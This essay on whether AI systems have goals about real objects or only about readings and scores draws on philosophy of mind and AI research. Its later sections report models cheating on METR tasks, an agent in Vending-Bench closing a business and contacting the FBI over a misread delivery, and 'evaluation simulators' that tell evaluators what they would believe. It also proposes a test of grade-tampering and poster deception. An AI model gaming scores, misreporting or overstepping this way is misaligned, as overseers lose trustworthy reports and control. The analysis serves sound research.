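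Dennett's answer to this type of case is that such machines are impossible in practice. With counts from 0 to 100, a list covering every possible year would need about $10^{731}$ entries. Small increases in what a system can do tend to multiply its internal complexity, so anything that succeeds in a wide range of situations must have some efficient internal organisation. He thinks this organisation probably involves something like a language in the brain. His argument is a good reason to expect inner structure in a versatile program, but a weaker one for the stockroom program, because a list that used only today's count would need just 101 entries.

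List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, changes Dennett's view in a way that avoids much of the objection. For him, the success of the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent but isn't what makes it one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and we don't think it is just a useful way of talking. On this version, the stance's success with the lookup table is misleading evidence that the table is an agent.

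List also considers the objection that AI systems are really just mechanisms. He replies, much as Franklin does about the calculator, that correctly describing a person as neurons and chemicals doesn't make it wrong to say that the person voted for a party because of its policies. This answers anyone who thinks that code excludes goals, but it doesn't show that a particular program has a goal about boxes. A realist can still ask which inner state the good predictions are evidence for. The answer matters most in new situations. A year of correct predictions in which no posters appeared gives little reason to trust a prediction about the first poster, unless we also know something about how the program chooses.

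Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead check whether AI systems have beliefs and desires under several rival theories. They consider language agents, which combine a language model with files that store observations, plans and goals in ordinary English. Their main example is a group of agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

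Interpretationists should say that this agent wanted a party, because without that goal its many conversations have little in common. Dispositionalists instead identify desires with tendencies to act. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The agent had such a disposition. Some dispositionalists also require conscious experience, so they might deny that the agent wanted a party.

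Stalnaker's definition also fits the stockroom program, but it doesn't settle whether the program's goal is about boxes or readings, because an order of 60 would bring about both the boxes and the readings if the program's beliefs were true.

Representationalists are closest to the realists who made the objection. They require an inner state that has content and causes behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents clearly meet this condition, because their stored sentences are in English and affect what they do. A realist could object that these sentences get their meaning from English speakers, so the sentences' aboutness is derived, like that of the name "boxes_on_shelf" in the stockroom program's code.

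Renaming the variable makes no difference to the stockroom program, but if somebody changed "Valentine's Day party" to "x7" in the agent's files, the agent would probably stop planning a party, because the language model responds to the words themselves. So the sentence's wording guides what the agent does, as well as informing human readers. Whether the sentence also means something to the agent is a separate question, and John Searle's Chinese room argument implies that the sentence means nothing to it.

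## The view that a program has no aboutness of its own

Searle's target was a group of programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate it, the program answers no, although the story doesn't mention this. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gives the name "strong AI" to the claim that such a program literally understands the story. To test the claim, he imagines doing the program's work by hand:

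1. He is locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so he sees only squiggles.
2. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by their shapes.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
4. Unknown to him, these people call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
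5. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's.

The man in Searle's Chinese room answers questions in Chinese by following a program, and he answers questions in English equally well. He knows that the English word "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but in Chinese he knows only which symbols follow which. He doesn't understand Chinese, though he would if running the right program were enough.

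Searle's conclusion is only about programs. He thinks that brains are machines and that other materials might also produce thought, but only if they have the same causal powers as brains. He thinks a simulation of understanding doesn't produce understanding, just as a simulation of lactation doesn't produce milk. In his view, a computer's apparent aboutness is in the minds of its programmers and users, because "our tools are extensions of our purposes". The stockroom program's target of 100 would then be the owner's goal, just as a shopping list records the shopper's.

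A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Cole and others suggest that running the program might create a mind distinct from the man's. If someone asked in Chinese, "What did you have for breakfast?", the answer wouldn't describe Searle's breakfast. This is a good reason not to treat Searle's ignorance of Chinese as proof that nothing there understands it, but it doesn't show that running the program produces understanding.

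### Adding a camera and motors

The story program had no contact with restaurants, whereas the stockroom program has a camera and can bring boxes to the shelf. Supporters of the robot reply think the room lacks this kind of contact, so they propose putting the computer in a robot that can see and move about.

Searle replies that a camera supplies only more symbols. Suppose a woman in a back room does the stockroom program's work by hand. Slips from the camera, covered in squiggles, come through a slot. She looks them up in a rulebook, changes a tally on the wall and pushes out another slip. That slip is an order for 60 boxes, but she has no idea that there are any boxes. Searle would say that her tally is about boxes only for the people who set up the room.

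Causal theories imply that she doesn't need to know. If the tally is about boxes because boxes make it change, her ignorance doesn't affect what it is about, just as a snapshot of Judy is still of Judy when someone mistakes her for her twin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor accepted that running a program isn't enough for having beliefs. But he thought Searle had shown only that a man passing symbols along is the wrong causal connection to the world, and that another connection could still be the right one. He admitted that nobody yet knew what it was.

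Searle is right that anyone who makes the robot reply concedes that handling symbols isn't enough, but this does little to weaken their case. The stockroom program running in Leeds is about the shelf in Leeds, even if a copy on an unused disc is about nothing. David Chalmers makes a similar point with a parody. A recipe isn't crumbly, but someone can still make a crumbly cake by following one.

Suppose the woman leaves her room, watches the shelf for a week, and notices that the tally goes up whenever a box arrives. We would naturally say she has discovered what the tally was about all along. Searle could reply that she has discovered only what the designers used it for. But she could still discover what the tally tracked if the designers had all died and nobody remembered the room's purpose.

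In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that even computation depends on an observer, because the molecules in a wall could be interpreted as running a word processor. Ned Block and others replied that a real computer would still have gone through the right states if its input had been different. If the stockroom program had counted 30 boxes, for example, it would have ordered 70. The wall doesn't meet this condition, so which program a machine runs isn't just a matter of interpretation.

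Searle's answer therefore doesn't defeat the robot reply if a state can be about something without anyone being aware of what it is about. Dennett accuses Searle of confusing the aboutness with the awareness. The woman clearly lacks the awareness, but whether the tally is about anything depends on the theory of aboutness. A causal theorist still has to decide whether a state is about its near or far causes, but the room doesn't make that harder.

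### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks how symbols could have a meaning that isn't "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more entries, never to a horse or a stone. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher it, as people have deciphered ancient scripts. But Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone learning a first language, and a program that has only symbols is closer to that position.

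Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's, because it concerns only symbolic AI, and that Harnad thinks it has a solution.

Harnad's remedy has three layers. The lowest consists of icons, internal copies of the patterns that things produce on the senses. By comparing icons, a system can judge how alike two horses look. But icons vary too much for it to identify a horse, so it also needs detectors that keep only the features that distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn these features from examples paired with names. The names form the third layer, where the system combines them into descriptions. If "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, then the system can define

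$$\text{zebra} = \text{horse} \;\&\; \text{stripes},$$

and recognise a zebra without ever having seen one.

The stockroom program already has much of this. It stores pictures and has a detector that distinguishes boxes from most other things. It can also combine "box", "on the shelf" and "100" into a description of a shelf it has never seen. These abilities connect its target, as well as its count, to boxes. A program that had no camera and took its count from numbers typed in by clerks would have no such connection of its own.

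Harnad's standard is much higher, though. He says that an icon doesn't mean its object any more than a camera's image does, and that a detector's output is only a label until the system can combine it systematically with other labels. He also requires the system to be able to discriminate, identify and describe *all* the things its symbols refer to. The program's records include suppliers, customers and thefts, none of which it can recognise through its camera, so by Harnad's test its grounding is partial at best.

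Even a program that passed might not have a goal about boxes in the sense that matters here. A detector only has to tell boxes from the alternatives it has been shown. If nobody has shown it a poster of a full shelf, its features may fit the poster just as well. Harnad discusses a similar case, in which people might have first given the name "gold" to fool's gold while still trying to pick out real gold. That seems plausible for people, who would correct themselves if a chemist explained the difference. But the detector alone doesn't determine whether the program was trying to pick out boxes or box-shaped patterns. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) notes that Harnad was concerned with connecting symbols to physical things and not with the general problem of aboutness, which none of the proposed solutions appears to solve.

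### Aboutness from experience

Harnad allowed that a system could pass his tests without capturing subjective meaning. He later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack something, such as the feeling of understanding. On the phenomenal intentionality view, original aboutness comes from conscious experience.

Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, explain phenomenal consciousness as what it is like to be in a mental state. In recent decades most philosophers had assumed that it was independent of aboutness. Terence Horgan and John Tienson challenged this assumption in 2002, as did Brian Loar in 2003, partly by considering a brain in a vat whose experiences match those of an ordinary person. When the person looks at a shelf of boxes, the brain also has an experience as of boxes on a shelf, and it doesn't seem to the brain that it is experiencing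 the electrodes that cause this. If its experience is still directed at boxes, aboutness doesn't require causes outside the brain.

The view also has an answer to the problem of near and far causes, which is that someone who looks at a box seems to see the box, not a pattern on their own retina, even though both cause the experience. Woodward argues that theories based only on the roles of states within a system can't give those states determinate content, and that adding causal connections to the world gives them the wrong content. For instance, red looks like a simple quality of a tomato's surface, but vision tracks a complicated tendency to reflect light. Woodward thinks these problems arise because causal relations alone can't make one thing be about another.

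Supporters of causal theories can deny this last claim, and they can ask why an experience should be about a box rather than just accompany one. Experience also doesn't determine which shelves a goal concerns. If the two identical programs in Leeds and York were conscious, their experiences would presumably match, but their goals would concern different shelves. Horgan and Tienson accept that reference to particular things also depends on a thinker's surroundings, so they need outside causes to explain this difference.

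On this view, if the stockroom program isn't conscious, it has no original aboutness, however good its model or detectors are. If it is conscious, its goals also depend on what it experiences, since experiencing only brightness wouldn't give it a goal about boxes. There is no agreed test for consciousness in programs, so an owner could read all the code and training records, and predict the program's orders well, without knowing whether it had a goal of its own.

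Leaving this unknown isn't enough reason to reject the view, since some facts are hard to find out. The main objection is that many thoughts and goals seem to be unconscious. For example, the owner still wants the shelf full while in a dreamless sleep. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) calls the phenomenal view a "nonstarter" as a general account for this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* raises the same difficulty for the strong version, which holds that all intentionality is phenomenal. Few philosophers hold that version, though Angela Mendelovici has defended it.

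Searle answers that a state with original aboutness must be at least potentially conscious. This covers the sleeping owner, who could wake up and think about the shelf. It doesn't obviously cover the early stages of vision, where scientists attribute representations of edges to processes that nobody can bring to consciousness. Sam Coleman suggests that the qualities we know from experience can also exist unconsciously. Preston Lennon argues that the phenomenal view of thought can resist the charge that it denies thoughts to creatures that have them, including the version of the charge based on unconscious thought in psychology.

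In *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011), Uriah Kriegel thinks that an unconscious state has the content that an ideal interpreter would attribute to it, so its aboutness derives from the interpreter's conscious states. An ideal interpreter might well attribute the goal of 100 boxes to the stockroom program. In that case the program's goal and the sleeping owner's goal would both have derived aboutness. Kriegel could still say that the owner's goal belongs to a conscious mind, but that would be a difference in ownership, not in what the two goals are about.

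### Picking things out without a model

Other critics doubt that an agent needs an inner model to deal with the world. Agre and Chapman, in *Pengi*, describe a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. The program's behaviour looks planned, although it has no explicit model of the world. They argue that everyday activity consists mostly of deciding what to do now, and that very simple machinery can produce orderly behaviour by interacting with its surroundings.

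The lecture notes *Situated Activity* give the example of a player that follows two rules. It runs away when something is chasing it, and it kicks through any wall it runs into. The player will run, hit a wall, kick and run again, though neither rule includes an instruction to repeat anything.

An ordinary program might store the coordinates of block-213 and the fact that it is next to bee-23. Pengi instead uses what Agre and Chapman call deictic representations, such as "the block I'm pushing" or "the bee on the other side of this block next to me". These pick out a thing by its relation to the agent and its role in what the agent is doing. They also reduce the searching a program has to do. With 30 blocks and 6 bees, a program that looked for any block next to any bee might have to check 180 pairs, while Pengi needs to consider only the block beside it.

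A stocking robot of this kind might have the single rule "fill the gap in front of me". It would walk along the shelf, reach the place where the thief took 12 boxes and fill it, without storing a count of 40. So it could do better than the stockroom program, even though it has no model of the whole shelf. But it couldn't order boxes for next week, and it couldn't keep one particular box for a customer if another box took its place. "The box in front of me" refers to whatever box is there, so a goal about one particular box requires some way of keeping track of it.

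Agre and Chapman therefore don't deny that agents can have goals about the world. The representations they describe pick out things by their relation to the agent, without a map of the world. The robot's representation "gap in front of me" could be wrong if a dark box looked like a gap.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) that basic minds have no representational content, and that only minds shaped by culture have it. One of their reasons is what they call the Hard Problem of Content. A tree's rings vary with its age, but it is hard to explain how this kind of regularity could produce something that can be true or false. In *Evolving Enactivism*, they say that treating basic cognition as contentless removes the need to solve this problem.

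Hutto and Myin think basic minds are directed at things without having content, and they call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". As Soutif and Márquez (2021) explain, most analytic philosophers instead equate being about an object with having content. According to *Radicalizing Enactivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ur-intentionality consists of an organism's dealings, responses and strivings, which can be meaningful for the organism without reference, truth or accuracy. So a frog can try to catch flies without having any state that represents a fly as being there. If it snaps at a pellet, its action fails, but it hasn't represented anything falsely.

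This view allows that there are goals about the world but denies that they require content. It is persuasive for the frog and perhaps for the stocking robot. It is harder to apply to the stockroom program, which subtracts 40 from 100 and orders 60 boxes that haven't arrived. After the theft, the program's mistake seems to be that it has the wrong number, which is hard to describe without content. Hutto and Myin could say that the number has content because people have practices of counting, and the program's designers gave it a part in those practices. The program's aboutness would then be derived. Their account of basic directedness is about living things, so it is also unclear whether a program that isn't trying to stay alive would have any.

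### What depends on whether the goal is original

Suppose a new owner buys the shop and starts selling bottles in crates of the same size. The camera software recognises the crates just as well, and the new owner reads the count as the number of crates. If the program has only derived aboutness, its goal is now to have 100 crates, as with Dennett's coin detector in Panama. If its aboutness is original, its goal might still be about the old boxes, and the new owner might be misreading the records. The program places the same orders in both cases. Dennett, who denies that any aboutness is original, would see no further fact to argue about.

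The difference matters more when we ask who wants the boxes. The woman in the back room follows the rulebook and sends an order for 60, but she doesn't want 60 boxes, and nobody would blame her if the order ruined the shop. Searle would say the goal is the owner's. If the program had an original goal, it and the owner might both want a full shelf, and they could come to disagree. If the owner then decided that 80 boxes were enough, changing the target would replace something the program wanted instead of just correcting a tool. That might still not matter morally, since an agent may need more than a goal of its own to be harmed when somebody changes it.

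Suppose the owner dies overnight and the program orders 60 boxes the next morning. On Searle's view, the program is carrying out a dead person's wishes, as a standing order at a bank might. If the goal is the program's own, the program itself still wants the boxes. The supplier delivers them either way, and whoever inherits the shop will have to change the target to stop the orders.

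## Whether trained systems track and pursue objects, readings or scores

We can ask what a program does when the picture, the stored count and the shelf don't match, even if we haven't settled whether its goal is its own. For a hand-written stockroom program, we could find out by reading the code. A trained network is harder to examine because nobody wrote its variables, and it may not contain a count of boxes or any model at all.

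### Recovering a model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a model that predicts its environment. This result is stronger than Conant and Ashby's theorem, which even a program that does the same thing every evening can satisfy.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed, and that the agent sees the whole state. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach this state eventually, then be in that one next", or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth $n$ is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's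 chance of success must be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

The method for recovering the model is like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an order arrives overnight with probability 0.9. An investigator tells the stockroom program to place ten orders, but first to press one of two buttons. If it presses red, it succeeds when at most $r$ orders arrive, and if it presses blue, when more than $r$ arrive. Blue is the better bet at $r = 8$, because more than eight orders arrive 74% of the time. Red is better at $r = 9$, because at most nine arrive 65% of the time. A program that bets well therefore switches from blue to red at $r = 9$, and the investigator can estimate that nine orders in ten arrive. If the true rate were 0.7, it would switch at $r = 7$. The investigator can repeat this for every state and action without looking inside the program.

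If $P$ is the true probability of a change and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate, then the error satisfies

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.9$ and goals up to 101 steps deep, the estimate from a perfect agent is wrong by at most 0.042. For an agent that succeeds half as often, the limit is only 0.06. But the theorem guarantees much less about rare events. If thieves have a 1% chance of coming each day, the limit for a perfect agent is 0.014, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent could succeed at all of these goals without having learned that thefts happen.

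An agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception. To choose the supplier most likely to deliver tomorrow, the program only has to rank the suppliers by reliability, so it makes the same choice whether their delivery rates are 90% and 60% or 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can work out even rough limits on the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered models still became more accurate on average as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

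### What the recovered model is about

Richens and colleagues point out that their theorem shows that a model is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the model is about boxes or pictures. If the agent sees the whole state, each state of the shelf has its own picture, so we could replace "the shelf holds 100 boxes" with "the camera shows 100 boxes" throughout the proof and every step would still work.

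The method also needs the agent's goals as an input. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which uses a model and a goal to find the right behaviour, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which uses behaviour and a model to find the goal. Their method uses behaviour and a goal to find the model. An investigator who doesn't know whether the program pursues boxes or pictures has only the behaviour, and so faces Davidson's problem of working out belief and desire together.

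Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, drops the assumption that the agent sees everything and allows it to choose at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, it must know the probabilities to do well. If someone leaves the lens cap on the stockroom camera, the program still has to know how often orders arrive to press the right button. It will never see an order arrive, so it could achieve its goal without knowing that it had.

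Cifuentes explains that these goals require almost no skill beyond the first choice, because the agent has unlimited time and can act at random afterwards. The result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. He adds that the oddness disappears if the goals are about observations. With the lens cap on, every picture is the same, so a program could be as good as possible at getting certain pictures while knowing nothing about deliveries. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also study agents that see only part of the state, in environments that an investigator can restart. Goyal and Yadav recover a model that predicts how the agent's observations change.

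So a program must know how boxes behave to succeed with the boxes themselves, but may not need that knowledge to succeed only with pictures of them. Before using these theorems, an owner has to count the boxes on days when the picture is misleading, to find out which kind of success the program has.

### A game board inside a network

Another way to look for a model is to examine the network itself. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps. The network received only the names of squares, such as "C4", without the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it proposed an illegal move only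 0.01% of the time. It did almost as well when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so it hadn't just memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small networks that predict what is on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. This shows that the activity contains information about the board, but not that Othello-GPT uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues altered the activity until the probe's output changed for one square, without changing the list of moves. If Othello-GPT uses the information, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

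The network's new predictions largely matched the altered board. In 1,000 tests, they contained an average of 0.12 errors when compared with that board, while the network's original predictions contained 2.68. In another 1,000 tests, Li and colleagues created boards that no legal game could reach, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

The list of moves corresponds to the reading in the stockroom example, and the internal board to the record. When Li and colleagues changed the record so that it no longer matched the reading, the network's output followed the record. But the network also used the reading to correct the record. In one example, they changed a disc at one layer and the next layer changed it back. The change lasted only after they repeated it at later layers. The stockroom program does much the same when it checks its count against a new picture.

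However, the experiment can't show whether the model tracks the board or only the record of moves. The moves completely determine the position, so nothing in Othello corresponds to an unseen theft. There was also never a physical board, because a computer generated the 20 million games.

Later work strengthened the evidence. Li and colleagues had found that linear probes, the simplest kind, were wrong more than 20% of the time. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network does store the board linearly, but it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. An investigator can therefore miss a variable by looking for a slightly different one. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models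 and found that all had learned similar features of the board. This gives some support to Wentworth's hypothesis that different minds arrive at the same abstractions, though all seven models had learned the same task.

### Good predictions without the expected law

A network can also predict extremely well without learning the model that people expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether it had also learned Newton's law of gravitation, on which the force between a planet and the sun is

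$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them.

Vafa and colleagues retrained the network on examples of the true forces, assuming that a network that already relied on Newton's law would learn them easily. The network's force predictions were poor. They then searched for the formula that best described the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. One of them was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law every time.

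Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained on Othello. These networks tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When they retrained one network to report the whole board, the board it reported often had some discs wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, because a probe shows what someone can read from a network's activity, while retraining shows what the network relies on when it learns something new.

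The same could happen in the stockroom. A network that learned only to predict the next picture might treat a shelf of 40 boxes and a shelf of 28 alike whenever they look the same to the camera. It would be very good at its task, and its model would be almost purely a model of pictures. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly warns that video generators can produce realistic futures and still be unreliable if they lose track of hidden states.

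It isn't clear how general the failure is. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) is about why no forces emerged in the network that Vafa and colleagues trained. According to *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026), one recent answer is that the network's design lacked constraints, and that models based on forces emerge only when designers build in specific biases. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravitation after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. Retraining may also damage what a network has already learned, so poor force predictions after retraining would be weaker evidence that it had never learned the law. The subtitle of *The Observer Effect in World Models*, "Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics", describes this worry.

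### Going after the wrong thing

A system might have a good model of objects and still pursue something else. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard early example. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still got past the obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level.

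Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define this kind of failure in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. The agent does as well as possible on the training objective in the situations it was trained on. In new situations, it does very badly on that objective but as well as possible on some other one. The definition excludes agents that simply stop working when conditions change.

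CoinRun doesn't distinguish pursuing objects from pursuing readings, since the coin and the end of the level are both things in the game, and the agents detected both through the same pixels. It does count against the idea that training with a reward always produces an agent that seeks the reward, because only the coin gave a reward and the agents went past it. Someone could reply that the agents wanted the reward but wrongly expected to find it at the end. To test this, we could show an agent many levels where it gets the reward at the coin and nothing at the end, without updating its weights, and see whether it starts going to the coin. If it can't learn this way, we have little reason to think it has any expectation about rewards.

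Different views of what fixes a goal also lead to different descriptions of the agents in this experiment. If the best interpretation of behaviour fixes it, the agents wanted to reach the end, because that goal predicts what they did in both kinds of level. Someone who thinks training fixes it could say that their goal was the coin, because touching it produced the reward, and that they failed to reach it.

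### Scores and cheating

More recent systems sometimes get a high score without doing the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the system completes half the time. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

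The figures differ because METR scored cheating in two ways. The difference between them measures how much cheating affected the result, but it doesn't explain why the model cheated. The model's goal might have been a high score. It might instead have thought the user wanted it to pass the test, or it might have wanted to finish the task and wrongly thought that a shortcut did so. Or training might have strengthened a habit of taking certain shortcuts without giving the model any goal about scores.

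Suppose the owner grades the stockroom program every evening from a photograph of the shelf. The program learns to have its boxes stacked along the front edge, where 60 look like 100. We can ask what the program would do if the owner announced that the grade would now depend on the shelf's weight.

- If the goal is a good grade, the program should stop arranging the front row and look for a way to make the shelf heavier, perhaps with bags of sand.
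- If the goal is a picture of a full shelf, it should go on stacking boxes at the front.
- If the goal is 100 boxes, it should order 40 more, and should have done so before the announcement if it knew how many it had.
- If stacking is only a habit, the program should keep doing it even after someone moves the camera and the trick no longer works.

All four programs could have had the same grades until then, so we can't use a gap between the score and the task to determine which of them we have. The gap is still good evidence that the system isn't reliably doing the task.

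### An agent that loses track of its stock

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of Andon Labs also tested language models on a job very close to the stockroom. The model runs a simulated vending machine business. It orders goods from suppliers by email, has them put in the machine, sets prices and pays a small daily fee.

Some models made a profit in most of their runs, but all of them had runs that went badly wrong. One cause was misreading delivery schedules. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the expected delivery date as proof that its goods had arrived. It told an assistant program to put them in the machine, but this failed because they hadn't arrived yet. The model decided that the business had failed, rather than that the delivery was late, and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson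 found that models rarely recovered from episodes like this.

The model's record of its stock was wrong, and a new reading (the failed attempt to fill the machine) was evidence of the error. It's hard to describe this without saying that the model had a false belief about the goods. If the record had been only about the model's own emails and expected dates, the failed attempt would not have shown that the record was wrong. The model did respond to the failure, so its record wasn't completely cut off from its readings, but it changed a different belief instead of the false one.

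These runs are better evidence of what the models tracked than of what they pursued, because their task was to make money and the stock was only a means to it. Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in late 2025, lasts a simulated year and scores a model by its final bank balance. Its suppliers can deliver late or try to exploit the model, so confusing expected stock with actual stock should lose a model more money. But the balance alone doesn't show whether a model kept track of its stock, since good prices could make up for lost goods.

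### Asking the system what it believes

If the program can answer questions, the owner could ask it how many boxes there are. Friedl and colleagues study whether training can make the answer honest. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" describes facts that the people asking can't observe directly.

They represent the environment as a diagram of variables and their causes, including what the agent sees, the question, the answer and the reward. The agent has a diagram of its own, $\mathcal{M}^A$, which may be wrong. An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. So the answer $y$ to a question about the variable $Y$ is honest if, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

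$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \ge \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}).$$

After the unseen theft, a program that answers "40" is honest but not truthful.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent's diagram has the same variables as the true one, that the agent isn't mistaken about what it observes, and that each question clearly refers to one variable. They also consider only "robustly capable" agents, which make the best possible choice however conditions change. Their example is a program that answers questions about the weather, with rewards that depend on the real weather. If it learns that its wind gauge has jammed and always shows no wind, it works out the wind from its other measurements instead.

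During training, an evaluator rewards the answers that the evaluator believes are right. Besides an honest agent, this could produce an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Friedl and colleagues prove two results:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions, a training method that doesn't favour one robustly capable agent over another may still produce an evaluation simulator.

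Suppose a program reports how many boxes are on a shelf, and a clerk grades its answers by looking at the shelf from the doorway. The clerk is right every time for 1,000 days, so an honest program and an evaluation simulator would both get perfect grades. Then somebody puts a poster of 100 boxes in front of the shelf. The program also has a scale, which shows the weight of 40 boxes. An honest program answers "40", but an evaluation simulator answers "100" because the clerk would believe it.

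The second result shows that this can happen, not that it is likely. Real training methods favour some kinds of network, such as simpler ones, which might make the honest program or the simulator more likely. The result also applies only to training that depends on the agent's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest trying feedback based on the network's internal states as well.

The theorem also sets aside whether the program has a variable for boxes and whether the owner's word "boxes" refers to it. Even if both were true, the program's answer might not be what it believes about the boxes. A false answer of "100" therefore isn't evidence that the program tracks only pictures. An evaluation simulator needs a good model of the clerk, but it could also have an accurate count of the boxes.

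The program's orders might reveal more than its answers. If it answers "100" but orders another 60 boxes, it probably believes there are 40. Richens and colleagues show that their betting method can be adapted to recover the agent's own model of the world, accurate or not, provided that its choices are close to the best ones according to that model. But the investigator still has to know the program's goal. If the goal were to please the clerk, the order for 60 boxes might have some other explanation.

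### An experiment to separate the candidates

A good test would offer actions that each change only one of the things the program might be pursuing. Suppose the picture, the count and the shelf are all at 40, and the owner has already entered a failing grade for the day. The program can take one of four actions that require equal effort.

| Action | Picture | Count | Shelf | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
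| Have 60 boxes put at the back, out of view and unlogged | 40 | 40 | 100 | Fail |
| Hang a poster, with the count locked | 100 | 40 | 40 | Fail |
| Overwrite the count | 40 | 100 | 40 | Fail |
| Change the grade | 40 | 40 | 40 | Pass |

The investigator should train the program on each action's effects separately, without rewarding or punishing any of these choices. Otherwise the program might just learn a rule against posters. The program should also have good reason to think that nobody will find out what it chose. The investigator could then measure how much the program would give up for each result by varying the sacrifice each one requires.

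One choice isn't enough to show what the program is pursuing, because the program may have wrongly predicted what an action does. The investigator could check this by altering one internal variable at a time, as Li and colleagues did. If the program chooses the hidden delivery, the investigator could change its internal prediction so that the delivery brings no boxes, and leave its predictions about the picture, the count and the grade unchanged. If the program then stops choosing the delivery, its choice depended on the predicted number of boxes.

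The positions on aboutness would draw different conclusions from the result.

| Position | If the program chooses the hidden delivery | If it hangs the poster |
|---|---|---|
| Goals are only about inputs or the model | The input version is wrong about this program, but the model version survives | The input version is right about this program |
| A goal set on a hidden variable is about the world | The goal is about boxes if altering the variable for boxes changes the choice | The goal is on the variable for pictures |
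| Causes and information fix aboutness | The goal is about this shelf if its boxes cause changes in the relevant variable | The goal is about this camera's pictures if they cause changes in the relevant variable |
| Learned or evolved functions fix it | The program succeeds if training kept it for filling the shelf | The program has failed if training kept it for filling the shelf, but not if training kept it for full pictures |
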